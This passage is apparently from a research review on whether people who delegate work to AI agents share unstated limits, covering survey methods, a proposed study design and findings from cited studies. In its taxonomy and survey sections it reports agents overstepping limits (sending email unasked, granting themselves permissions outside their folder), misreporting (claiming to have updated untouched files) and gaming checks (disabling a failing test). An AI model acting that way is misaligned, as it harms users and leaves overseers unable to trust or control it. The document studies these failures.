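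The positions predict different patterns:

| Position | Where most of the variance should be |
|---|---|
| Everyone shares a core of limits | Task, because of the exceptions; little anywhere else |
| What people want depends on their culture | Culture and culture-by-task |
| What people want depends on their own values | Person |
| What people want depends on their other plans | Person-by-task |
| People construct preferences when asked | Noise, and differences between wordings of the question |
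| Agents should follow the norms of their role | Culture or community, when the question is what a good assistant would do |
| Agents should learn from each delegator | Person, with little person-by-task |

Critics who say that meaning depends on the situation also expect much of the variance to come from the task, since each vignette describes a different situation. Researchers could distinguish this view from the universalist's by listing the exceptions from one set of vignettes and using the list to predict the answers to a new set. Universalists expect the predictions to be accurate, whereas Chapman, who thinks nobody could list all the relevant circumstances, should expect the list to keep missing cases.

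The total variance in people's answers matters, as well as how much of it each source explains. For yes-or-no answers, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share who say yes. It is 0.25 when people split evenly and about 0.02 when 98% say yes. Even if culture accounted for most of that 0.02, a designer could safely ignore cultural differences.

### Results that would refute each position

Suppose researchers set the threshold at 95% and list the exceptions before surveying 300 people in each of ten unrelated cultures. The threshold is arbitrary, but neither side can change it after seeing the answers. With 300 people, an observed rate of 95% has a margin of error of about two and a half percentage points. If 90% of people in a culture held a limit, it would be clearly below the threshold there, while a rate of 94% would be inconclusive.

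Universalists claim that people who delegate tasks share at least two limits, one on needless destruction and one on exceeding authority. They are wrong if either limit falls clearly below the threshold for tasks outside the listed exceptions. They are also wrong if people endorse both limits but disagree about which acts break them, or readily accept agents that break them. If other limits passed, universalists could claim those instead, but they would need new data to test the new list.

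A short list of intentions would be enough to refute the critics if it passed in all ten cultures, people applied its wording to concrete cases in the same way, and their choices matched their answers. The critics could still be right about intentions not on the list. For example, people might share intentions about backups but differ in their preferences about the recycle bin.

Some people think agents should follow the norms of a role. To test this view, researchers can use the same vignettes but need to ask respondents both what they would want and what a good assistant could reasonably do. If people in one community disagree as much about what is reasonable as about what they want, that would count against the view, because an agent would have no settled norm to follow.

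Learning from the delegator works only if her past answers help predict her next one. Researchers could test this by recording how she judges twenty tasks and using those answers to predict her judgement of a twenty-first. If their predictions are no more accurate than guessing the most common answer in the population, the agent gains nothing from studying her. This could happen because her wishes change unpredictably from task to task, in which case the agent would have to keep asking. It could also happen because nearly everyone gives the same answer, as universalists expect.

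## Methods for finding out what people leave unsaid

All of these tests require asking people about something they didn't think to mention, and the question itself may give them the idea. Researchers have tried to avoid this in several ways, from letting people talk freely to watching what they do with a working agent.

### Open interviews

Open interviews are good at finding limits that nobody had listed beforehand. Goyal and colleagues interviewed ten people for 45 minutes each about an imaginary agent that would sell a used camera for them. They had already simulated more than 30 negotiations between a selling agent and a buying agent and picked out six common failures. In one, the selling agent accepted a price just below the owner's minimum. In another, it agreed to a phone call that its instructions didn't cover. Participants read a transcript of each failure and said aloud what they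 thought the agent should have done.

From the recordings, Goyal and colleagues drew six matters on which a person and an agent need to agree:

- what the agent has to know before it starts, such as whether the camera is scratched
- how far it may decide things for itself
- how it should do the work, for example by lowering the price gradually
- how its behaviour will affect the owner's reputation
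- what counts as ethical, such as whether it should tell buyers that it is a bot
- when and how it should contact the owner

Reputation is not among the core intentions that universalists propose, although it came up repeatedly. Goyal and colleagues write in one place that all ten participants worried about it and in another that most did. The participants disagreed on other points. One called selling below the minimum price "breaking the rules and unacceptable", while another thought it was fine because negotiations are flexible. Most wanted the agent to admit to being a bot, but two feared that buyers would take advantage of this.

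Ten interviews are too few to estimate an endorsement rate. All ten people discussed boundaries on what the agent may do alone, but even if they had been a random sample, up to 26% of the population might not care about such boundaries (at 95% confidence, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). The sample was far from random, since they all worked for one US organisation, knew what an agent was and had had a disappointing experience in an online marketplace. They were also reacting to failures the researchers had selected. All ten found it hard to imagine in advance what might go wrong, so interviews may miss even limits that everybody wants.

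### Vignette surveys

Vignettes let researchers measure how common a judgment is, because thousands of people can judge the same short case. In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) used them to ask Americans how much, if any, of 100 tasks they would hand over to AI, ranging from medical diagnosis to breaking up with a romantic partner. On average, respondents didn't want full automation for any task. They barely agreed with each other more than chance would predict. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.063 when people imagined doing the task themselves and 0.174 when they imagined asking someone else.

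These answers predate today's agents and concern how much to delegate, not the limits on a delegated task. Each task got about five answers in each version. Each questionnaire covered only one task, so nobody can tell whether someone who refused help with cleaning the house dislikes AI in general or just enjoys cleaning.

The wording of a question can also change people's answers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Veselý (2015), in *Elicitation of normative and fairness judgments*, had people rate every possible offer. They rated offers of up to half the money about as appropriate as fair, but rated higher offers more appropriate than fair. Similarly, a survey that asks whether an agent "may" empty the recycle bin could get a different share of yes answers than one that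 asks whether respondents would want it to.

Respondents may also give whatever answer makes them look good. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Dimant and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to measure norms, reports one test in which this bias was small and not statistically significant. The bias is probably minor for most errands, since people aren't ashamed of wanting to keep their backups. But an employee might not admit that he would let an agent read a colleague's email.

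### Choices between finished outcomes

Researchers can avoid naming a limit by showing people two finished jobs. For example, the office worker might choose between a disk with 40 gigabytes free and no backups, and one with 25 gigabytes free and the backups intact. Varying the amount of free space shows how much the backups are worth to her, which the argument from usefulness left open. If each gigabyte is worth $\beta$ and intact backups are worth $\gamma$, a common model gives the probability that she keeps the backups as

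$$P(\text{keep}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\gamma - \beta\,\Delta)}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the extra space she would gain by losing them. She is equally likely to choose either disk when $\Delta = \gamma/\beta$. If that happens at 60 gigabytes, her backups are worth 60 gigabytes to her. Researchers should estimate this figure for individuals as well as for the group, because an average would hide the few people to whom backups are worth far more.

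The method can miss how the agent got its result. Two disks may look identical even though one agent gave itself administrator rights, so respondents need to see a record of what each agent did. They should also see only what a delegator would know on the day the agent finishes, because someone who reads that the landlord asked for the lease a week after the agent deleted it will probably judge the deletion more harshly.

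### Paying people to predict the common answer

In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) had respondents read about a situation and rate each possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. Respondents get a bonus if their rating matches the most common one. They can't confer, so they have to look for an answer that stands out, and Krupka and Weber assume that a shared norm makes one stand out. The scale has no neutral option because respondents might all choose it just because it was easy to coordinate on.

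Researchers convert the four ratings to numbers from $-1$ to $1$ and average them to get $N(a)$, the social appropriateness of action $a$. Krupka and Weber then suppose that a person values an action at

$$u(a) = V(\pi(a)) + \gamma N(a)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the money it brings, $V$ is what that money is worth to the person and $\gamma$ is how much the person cares about norms. They tested this on the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to divide some money with another. Ratings from one group helped predict how other people divided the money. Players were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate rather than something inappropriate.

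Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, applied the task to delegation. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. Half rated the divisions as choices the player made himself, and the rest rated them as choices made by a language model to which he had delegated the decision. Respondents received £0.75, plus £0.50 if their rating of a randomly selected division matched the most common rating in their group.

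In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject each offer in an ultimatum game. In one group the offer came from a person, in another it came from a model acting for a person, and in a third a model decided whether to reject a person's offer. The table shows how much the average rating changed when a model divided the money or made the offer. Asterisks mark differences that remained statistically significant after Niszczota and Antoniou corrected for 11 comparisons.

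| Amount given or offered, out of 10 | UK: appropriateness of the division | US: appropriateness of rejecting the offer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.171* | −0.036 |
| 4 | −0.209* | +0.082 |
| 5 | −0.196* | +0.064 |
| 6 | −0.124* | +0.118* |
| 8 | −0.063 | +0.150* |
| 10 | +0.074 | +0.169* |

British respondents rated eight of the 11 divisions as less appropriate when a model made them, including every division that favoured the player it worked for. Americans thought it more appropriate to reject a generous offer from a model than the same offer from a person, but saw no significant difference between a model and a person rejecting an offer. Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people expect a model not to be stingy when it alone decides, and not to be too generous with the money of the person it works for. The second expectation seems very much like one a delegator would leave unsaid.

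These effects are small: even the largest difference is less than a third of the 0.67 gap between neighbouring ratings. The equal split had the highest average rating whether a person or a model made it, yet only about 40% of respondents picked it as the most appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou also caution that they studied norms rather than behaviour, using two games in two rich Western countries.

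### Why a perceived norm is not an intention

These respondents weren't delegating anything, and they earned their bonus by predicting other people's answers. Suppose 55% of office workers want an agent to leave the recycle bin alone, 45% want it emptied, and everyone knows this. Anyone who wants the bonus will say that emptying it is inappropriate. The task would then show complete agreement among workers who are almost evenly split.

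People who don't know how opinion is divided may also give answers that are too similar. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) distinguishes a person's own view of what is appropriate from her belief about the average view of others. In one version of its model, her belief about others' views is closer than her own view to the expectation that everyone started with. If everyone guessed halfway between their own view and that shared expectation, the standard deviation of the guesses would be half that of their own views. Because such guesses understate disagreement, they are a poor test of whether people disagree.

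Niszczota and Antoniou mention earlier research on self-driving cars in which people agreed that a car should sacrifice its driver if that would save more lives, but didn't want to own a car that would do so. The norm they shared for the car differed from what they would have wanted as its owners.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters less in practice. König-Kersting (2021), in *On the Robustness of Social Norm Elicitation*, ran two experiments with more than 1,200 participants. When he asked people for their personal beliefs, without paying for matches, the pattern of answers was essentially the same. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014), ratings were stable whether respondents had the role of dividing the money, receiving it or watching as a bystander.

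But those results come largely from the dictator game, which has a strong norm of equal sharing. When almost everyone accepts a norm, people's own views will match their guesses about others anyway. *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (2020) similarly found the method robust to other eye-catching answers as long as people had clear expectations about what was appropriate. Nobody has shown that people have clear expectations about recycle bins. Charness and colleagues warn that the task is hard to interpret when several norms might apply, and that it is poor at detecting when personal beliefs differ from a group's norm.

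They also describe a two-step alternative, in which researchers first ask respondents what they themselves think, without a bonus, and then pay them for guessing how many others gave each answer. The first answers are evidence about shared intentions, and the guesses are useful to those who think an agent should follow norms. Researchers can also change whose answers people predict, as Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) did in *When in Rome* for tipping and punctuality. The office worker in Leeds could predict what her colleagues there would say about the shared folder, and then what people in Osaka would say.

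### Trials with working agents

In a trial, participants give a job to a real agent, and researchers record when they interrupt it, what they undo and whether they use it again. Unlike a survey, a trial directly measures what people do when keeping a limit takes time or money.

Trials can also miss things people care about. Participants have little reason to care about files the researchers made up, and they may assume the researchers have kept copies. They can't object to damage they haven't noticed, so researchers need to show them a full record afterwards and ask again. A trial also ends too early for some losses to matter, since a person may not miss her backups until the disk fails two years later.

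### Expectations written by experts

A benchmark tests agents against requirements its authors wrote down, so it measures users' intentions only if the authors know what those are. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) has 205 scenarios built around the actions that apps can perform on an iPhone. One of its examples is the request "Delete old documents to free up space," which Sirdeshmukh and Wetter take to exclude active projects and files without backups.

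A language model drafted each scenario and made it harder until another model failed it. An author then revised the draft, and two independent experts reviewed it. The experts judged whether an agent could discover the hidden requirement, whether users would generally share the expectation and whether the scoring was objective. A scenario was kept only if the reviewers were unanimous, at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed.

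Sirdeshmukh and Wetter don't report asking any lay people what they would expect. Their human annotators only checked whether a model had applied the scoring rules correctly. Unanimity among three people is weak evidence of what everyone wants. Even if the three had been a random sample of users, up to 63% of users could disagree with them at the 95% confidence level ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that the scenarios reflect their own perspectives and may not represent other cultures, age groups or levels of technical skill.

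In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's earphones so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earphone each. The left-right balance is set well to the right, and to pass, the agent must centre it and switch the sound to mono. This is sensible for most pairs of listeners, but the balance is an accessibility setting, and a user who had moved it because she hears badly in one ear might want it left alone, or at least put back afterwards.

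The best of the 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. Without answers from ordinary people, nobody can tell how many of the failures would have bothered a user. Agents also couldn't ask questions during the test, although many people would presumably rather answer one than lose a document. Researchers could address both problems cheaply by showing a few hundred ordinary people each request and what the agents did, then counting how many object.

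### Language models standing in for people

Having a language model answer in place of the respondents would be cheaper still. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested this on decisions about sharing personal data, which are closely related to the limit on confidentiality. Nine models predicted 9,400 answers that 1,000 people had given in five published studies. The models could use information about each person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy and, in three of the studies, details such as age.

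The most accurate model was right 40.4% of the time. Most of the questions had four or five possible answers, and a near miss counted as wrong, so this is well above chance but not nearly accurate enough to replace a respondent. Giving the models information about people's experience and attitudes raised average accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points over giving them no information about those people. People's attitudes alone were often less useful for predicting their answers than their experience with AI, apparently because what people say about privacy differs from what they do. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference.

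Models given no information about a person tended to default to an average user. They were least accurate for people unusually worried about privacy and, once they had personal details, for heavy users of AI. This is a serious problem for research on universal intentions, because a thousand simulated respondents who all resemble the average will agree with one another even if real people would not. Researchers could still use models to find confusing questions before a survey starts, but not to estimate how many people want a limit.

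### How a study can create agreement

Asking people about a specific limit can lead them to agree with it. If researchers ask an open-ended question about what an agent should avoid, perhaps 5% of people will mention backups, because most people don't list what seems obvious. If researchers ask whether the agent should leave the backups alone, 97% may say yes, including some who had no view until they were asked. The true endorsement rate is probably between these two figures.

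One way to estimate it is to include decoys, which are invented limits that hardly anyone could care about, such as a rule against opening files in alphabetical order. Suppose a share $g$ of people agree to a decoy simply because someone suggested it. If a share $s$ really want some other limit, and the rest agree to it as readily as they would to a decoy, the share who say yes is

$$y = s + (1-s)\,g, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{y-g}{1-g}$$

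With $y = 0.97$ and $g = 0.4$, the corrected rate is 95%. This is probably still too high, because a sensible limit is easier to agree with than a silly one. Charness and colleagues describe a related error in research on norms, in which a method indicates a shared expectation about actions that are all morally neutral.

Obvious cases also inflate agreement. Suppose 98% of people agree about easy cases and 60% about hard ones. Average agreement will be 90% in a survey with eight easy cases and two hard ones, but 68% in a survey with two easy cases and eight hard ones. Expert review pushes benchmarks towards the higher figure because requiring unanimity removes the scenarios on which reasonable people differ. Researchers can avoid this by collecting tasks from daily life and choosing which ones to use before anybody judges them.

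Finally, a few tasks can't represent all the tasks that people delegate, however many respondents judge them. With $T$ randomly chosen tasks and $n$ respondents, the standard error of the average endorsement rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{task}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{task}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{person}}$ measure how much rates vary between tasks and answers between people. If rates vary between tasks by 10 percentage points, a study of four tasks has a standard error of at least 5 points even with a million respondents. With 100 tasks, that minimum falls to 1 point.

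### A worked study design

The following design tests whether nearly all delegators want an agent to stay within its authority and avoid destruction the task doesn't call for. It combines open recall, choices between outcomes and a trial with real stakes, and keeps the 95% threshold.

**Countries and tasks.** The researchers work in Britain, Hungary, Turkey, Georgia, Egypt, Tanzania, Indonesia, Japan, the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and the Quechua-speaking parts of Peru. The languages of these places belong to ten families. In each place, 50 people spend a week noting every errand they hand to a person or a machine. The researchers publish their list of exceptions, such as demolition and fire, and then draw tasks at random from the notes until they have 60 ordinary tasks and 20 that fall under an exception. They may replace a task that people elsewhere couldn't understand, but not one that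 seems too obvious or strange.

The study samples 1,500 people in each country, from the general population where possible. Each respondent gets 12 ordinary tasks and 4 exceptions, so every task has 300 respondents in every country.

**Open recall.** Before seeing any agent's work, half the respondents write out the instructions they would give for two of their tasks. They then answer the question, "The agent has finished, and you are furious. What did it do?" People who don't know the purpose of the study sort the answers. This step is meant to reveal limits the researchers missed, as happened with reputation in the camera interviews. The other half skip the step so that the researchers can test whether it makes people more cautious later.

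**Choices between outcomes.** For each task, respondents see two pairs of finished jobs, one for each limit, with a record of what each agent did. In each pair, one agent kept to the limit and the other broke it and finished a minute sooner. The questions never mention destruction or authority, and respondents say only which job they would rather come back to. If they favour the careful agent much more often in later pairs than in the first, they are learning the limit from the study. For two of the tasks, they also guess how many people in their country chose as they did, and earn money for a close guess. This measures the perceived norm separately from their own choice.

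Careless respondents matter a lot when the threshold is this high. If 5% of people click at random, a limit that 95% of the others want will score only about 93%. Each respondent therefore also sees three pairs in which one agent didn't do the job, and the researchers replace anyone who prefers that agent more than once. They have to test these checks first. Niszczota and Antoniou dropped one of theirs after many people failed it, probably because its wording was ambiguous.

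**Trial.** A month later, 100 respondents from each country spend an hour typing up 40 old letters, and earn a fee for each typed copy that still exists at the end of the day. They need to clear some space on the computer, and choose between two agents for the job after reading accurate records of each. One asks before deleting anything, which takes a minute of their time. The other never asks, and in one run out of five it deletes ten of the typed copies. Ten letters take 15 minutes to type, so choosing the second agent saves a minute but loses an average of three minutes' pay.

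For half the participants, the questions take ten minutes instead, and the agent that never asks is the better choice. When the questions take one minute, universalists expect almost everyone to choose the agent that asks, but they don't necessarily expect this when the questions take ten. A second job tests authority in the same way, with an agent that saves time by opening an account in the participant's name. All participants agree beforehand that they may lose pay.

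**Analysis.** Each limit has 600 endorsement rates, one for each ordinary task in each country. The researchers flag a rate if 277 or fewer of the 300 respondents choose the careful agent. They then put that task to 300 new people in the same country, and count a failure only if the result is that low again. If the true rate were exactly 95% everywhere, chance alone would flag about 18 of the 600 rates, but three or more failures would occur in only about 2% of studies, assuming the rates are independent. A task with a true rate of 90% would count as a failure about 86% of the time.

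A limit is refuted if it has three confirmed failures, or if more than one in ten of the people who chose the careful agent in the survey choose the careless one in the trial to save a minute. In the 20 exceptions, most respondents should accept the agent that broke the limit. If most don't, the researchers' list of exceptions is wrong.

**Stopping rule.** The researchers count confirmed failures after each country and stop testing a limit when the count reaches three. The count can never go down, so checking it after every country doesn't raise the 2% risk of a false refutation. The researchers may not stop early just because the results look good. Even if no task failed in any country, the limit could still fail on up to 5% of the tasks people delegate. They also may not recruit more people after the last country just because a rate came out at 92% when they had hoped for 95%.

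## Whether users agree on the limits of a delegated task

Studies so far have been much smaller than this, and most were designed to find out what annoys users or to predict which data they will share. They still give a first idea of where people agree. Nearly all the students in one experiment wanted an agent to ask before it sent an email, whereas a panel of Americans split almost evenly over whether an assistant could pass on their login details.

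### An email nobody can take back

In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech give five tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales. The table shows three of the average ratings and the standard deviation of the last one.

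| Task | Success | Trust | Should ask before acting | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 1.27 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 0.81 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 1.47 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 1.39 |
| Check which assignment file is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 1.39 |

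Only one set of 20 whole-number ratings has an average of 4.65 and a standard deviation of 0.81: sixteen 5s, two 4s, a 3 and a 2. So 18 of the 20 students gave one of the two highest ratings. With so few students, the true share among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

They agreed much less about the other tasks. Ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 would have a standard deviation of 1.45, and three of the other four tasks came close to that. Kendall's W, which measures how far people rank items in the same order, tells a similar story. It runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. If $\bar r_j$ is the average rank of task $j$, then for five tasks without ties

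$$W = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{5} (\bar r_j - 3)^2$$

The students apparently agreed about the email and not much else. If they had all ranked the email as the task that most needed a question, and had agreed on nothing else, its average rank would be 5 and each of the other four tasks would average 2.5. $W$ would then be $(4 + 4 \times 0.25)/10 = 0.5$, or higher with ties. The actual $W$ was 0.44.

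Yet the students accepted the general rule. When asked at the end whether they preferred to approve important actions, they gave an average rating of 4.60, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Again, only one set of ratings fits these figures, in which 18 students chose 4 or 5 and two chose 3.

Pochampally and colleagues call the reaction to the email *delegation regret*. The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. But the task was to have the email sent. One student admitted telling the agent to send it and still thought it should have waited for someone to review the draft. An agent with that instruction would ordinarily have legal authority to send the email. The students' unstated intention seems to have been closer to "send it once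 I've read it".

The unanimous comments are weaker evidence than the ratings, because the students were asked about the most confusing or risky part of the task, and sending is the obvious answer. They also gave the email the lowest success rating of the five, so some may have wanted a preview because they disliked the draft. The schedule is a clearer example of regret over a job done well. Its average success rating was 4.30, but eight students were surprised that the agent had also saved a file in their folder.

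The email was irreversible and also reached another person. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these two factors. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. To test the limit on irreversible steps by itself, researchers would need an irreversible task that nobody else would see, such as wiping backups. They would also need to vary the order of the tasks, since every student did the email task second.

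### What users complain about

To build the taxonomy of failures in *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, and left out complaints that the agent wasn't capable enough. They drew up categories from 120 posts, then had a language model suggest any they had missed and label the whole collection. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Checked against human labels on 95 posts, it was usually right when it reported a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

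The taxonomy, called MANDATE, has 23 kinds of failure in seven groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | The agent runs on without making progress |
| Adherence | 26.8% | It rewrites a whole project after an order to fix two lines |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It says it updated a file that it never changed |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | It publishes code changes without asking |
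| Social norms | 6.8% | It gives in to the user against the evidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | It disables a failing test instead of fixing the fault |

About a third of the failures concern something on the universalist's list of candidate core intentions, such as truthful reporting or staying within authority. Nearly a quarter involve wasted time, computing power or money, which the list doesn't mention. "Don't waste my money" may belong on it, although people would probably disagree about how much spending by an agent counts as waste.

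These figures can't show how many people want each limit, because they depend partly on how often agents break it, and people who don't mind have little reason to post. So Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users. Each participant read descriptions of five kinds of failure and rated them from 1 (not at all serious) to 5 (extremely serious), so each kind had 14 to 17 raters.

Bypassing security controls had an average rating of 4.24. In one scenario, an agent allowed to edit files in only one folder gave itself permission to change a settings file elsewhere, much as the office worker's agent might give itself administrator rights. Exposing information averaged 4.14. The ratings were much lower for stopping before the job was finished (2.35), asking for unnecessary confirmation (1.93) and misstating which tools the agent had (1.83).

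High averages suggest wide agreement but don't prove it, since an average of 4.24 is possible even if nearly one person in five considers the failure not at all serious. The definitions also take for granted when asking is appropriate, which is what people are most likely to disagree about. Mittal and colleagues define over-escalation as asking when it was clearly appropriate to act, and under-escalation as failing to ask before a consequential or hard-to-reverse step. People can agree that both are failures but disagree about whether to ask before emptying the recycle bin.

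A person may want a limit even if they give a low rating to the seriousness of crossing it. One participant's agent made changes outside the task. He discarded them all, did the job himself, and then started giving agents explicit boundaries. Yet he rated the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, on average, than people who hadn't but could imagine it happening. Perhaps they had learned to repair the damage. But the survey recruited people who delegate often, so it would have missed anyone who gave up on agents after losing a year's work to one. Participants also forgot many of the failures they had experienced. Before they saw the scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure, and nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it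 had experienced it.

### Which data an agent may share

Researchers have better data on confidentiality, because they have asked people about many separate items of information. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the US to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read requests, such as booking a flight, and decided whether the assistant could share particular data with the tool that would do the job. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never".

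Agreement depended heavily on the type of data. The published standard deviations imply roughly how people split, assuming that they treat every answer as either a yes or a no:

| Data | Standard deviation | Implied split |
|---|---|---|
| Music listening history | 0.125 | 98 to 2 |
| Hobbies and interests | 0.178 | 97 to 3 |
| Medical test results | 0.244 | 94 to 6 |
| Social Security number | 0.475 | 66 to 34 |
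| Passport documents | 0.485 | 62 to 38 |
| Account credentials | 0.498 | 54 to 46 |

Any fixed default for account credentials would be wrong for almost half of these people. They agreed about medical test results as much as about their taste in films, so sensitivity alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The tool that receives the data probably matters too. In travel requests, cloud storage held documents such as passport scans, and it was one of the tools people least often approved permanently.

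Most of these questions are about data a tool needs, and agreeing to share such data doesn't conflict with wanting an agent to keep secrets. But Wu and colleagues also included some data that the task didn't require. When participants had correctly judged an item to be unnecessary, 62.5% refused to share it and the rest shared it anyway. Most therefore chose confidentiality, but far from all. It is surprising that so many shared the data, because the researchers had asked about privacy at the start to make people more careful and had warned them that the assistant might collect too much.

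A universalist could say the other 37.5% made a mistake, and a critic could say they didn't care. A study of phone apps suggests first answers of this kind aren't very firm. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions on 111 tasks, such as whether to let an app see the user's contacts so that it can find friends. They also collected 307 short statements of people's privacy preferences, which a language model used to make the same decisions for them. When people who had disagreed with the model saw its choice and its reason, they preferred its choice 49% of the time. Some had presumably overlooked something. Others may have had no settled view and accepted the model's choice, as Slovic's research would suggest.

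### Two readings of the same answers

Wu and colleagues conclude that people's permission preferences are often similar and that a model can predict them well enough to make many decisions automatically. Flemings and Annavaram, who used 200 participants from Wu and colleagues' study to test simulated respondents, conclude that predicting individuals reliably would require much richer information about them. These conclusions are compatible because the two teams counted the answers differently.

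Flemings and Annavaram required a prediction to match one of the four answers exactly. Wu and colleagues trained and tested their model only on "always" and "never". When the task needed the data, more than half of the answers fell between those two, from people who wanted the assistant to ask again. The table shows how this changes the apparent agreement:

| Tool and purpose | Always | Yes, but ask next time | No, but ask next time | Never | Either yes |
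|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Music, entertainment | 68.3% | 30.2% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Calendar, work | 43.8% | 47.4% | 5.6% | 3.2% | 91.2% |
| Cloud storage, travel | 17.8% | 56.3% | 9.6% | 16.4% | 74.1% |
| Tax software, finance | 22.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% | 18.0% | 72.8% |

For the work calendar, 91% of respondents let the assistant share the data this time, but they were almost evenly divided on whether it should ask again. Combining the two kinds of yes therefore shows near agreement, even though no single answer had a majority. An agent needs both results because it has to decide whether to ask as well as whether to act.

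The studies also differed in how much information they gave their models about each person. Flemings and Annavaram provided no earlier decisions. Wu and colleagues' model was right 85.1% of the time with all the available earlier decisions, and 66.9% of the time with only background information such as age, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy. Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 were "always", so the 66.9% is not strong evidence of shared preferences, because a program that gave that answer every time would have been right 69.3% of the time.

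The model without a history was therefore less accurate than a program that hands over everything, whatever the question. But that program would hand over all the information people wanted to withhold, while the model handed over 31% of it. Kappa takes this difference into account. The kappa values below follow from the published error rates.

| Information used | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
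| None; always share | 69.3% | 0 |
| The person's background and attitudes | 66.9% | 0.31 |
| Also their decisions on 1 to 4 requests | 77.7% | 0.51 |
| Also their decisions on 4 to 16 requests | 85.1% | 0.67 |

By this measure, the model reached nearly half of its final score without seeing any of the person's own decisions. Most of that half probably reflects what people have in common, such as being more careful with a passport than a playlist, though some comes from the background information. The rest of the score came from the person's own decisions, and the first few helped most, perhaps because they showed how cautious the person was in general. A kappa of 0.67 is about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect prediction. The remaining gap could be due to people's inconsistency, differences the model didn't detect, or both.

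Past decisions clearly helped predict new ones, which supports having agents learn from their delegators. A stricter comparison would predict the most common answer to each question, which would be right more than 69.3% of the time if there are any items that most people refuse. For account credentials, though, the most common answer would be right only slightly more than half the time.

Wu and colleagues also report that 69.7% of pairs of participants had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data, but two people could reach 60% by chance. Their measure, Jaccard similarity, usually divides the number of items that both people allow by the number that at least one of them allows. If two people each allowed a random four-fifths of requests, roughly the rate in this study, both would allow 64% of them and at least one would allow 96%, so their similarity would be about 67%.

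The phone study found a similar gap between the language model's agreement with the group and its agreement with individuals. The model chose the majority's answer in up to 86% of tasks, yet it agreed with some individuals as little as 27% of the time. Matching the majority counts as a success whether 99% or 51% of people chose that answer. When Groschupp and colleagues gave the model people's own privacy statements, its agreement with some of them rose to as high as 100%, but its agreement with others fell, partly because people's statements didn't always match their decisions.

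### The evidence for each limit

These studies bear on the six candidate limits very unevenly:

| Candidate limit | Closest evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Take no irreversible step without consent | 18 of 20 students wanted the agent to ask before sending an email | Near complete for the email, unknown for other irreversible steps |
| Stay within authority | 17 users gave bypassed security controls an average of 4.24 out of 5 for seriousness | Probably wide for flagrant breaches, unknown for doubtful ones |
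| Keep confidential what it learns | 62.5% refused to share data they knew was unnecessary | A majority overall, and an almost even split on account credentials |
| Limit side effects | 8 of 20 students mentioned their surprise at an extra file | At least a substantial minority |
| Report truthfully | 17.3% of reported failures were misrepresentations | Unknown, and some falsehoods seem not to matter much |
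| Remain stoppable | No direct evidence | Unknown |

Eight of the twenty students mentioned the extra file, but that count is a minimum because nobody asked the other twelve about it. One of the eight objected mainly that the agent hadn't said what it had done, so he might not have minded the side effect itself if the agent had reported it.

People also seem to care about some false reports much more than others. An agent that wrongly says it can't send emails is a nuisance, but its user finds out as soon as it sends one. A false report that it has finished the work can go unnoticed for weeks. Mittal and colleagues list this kind of misreporting among the failures that users consider serious and hard to notice. Across all 23 kinds of failure, people tended to consider the ones that were harder to notice more serious. A narrower limit, such as "never claim to have done something you haven't",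 may therefore have more support than a general rule of truthfulness.

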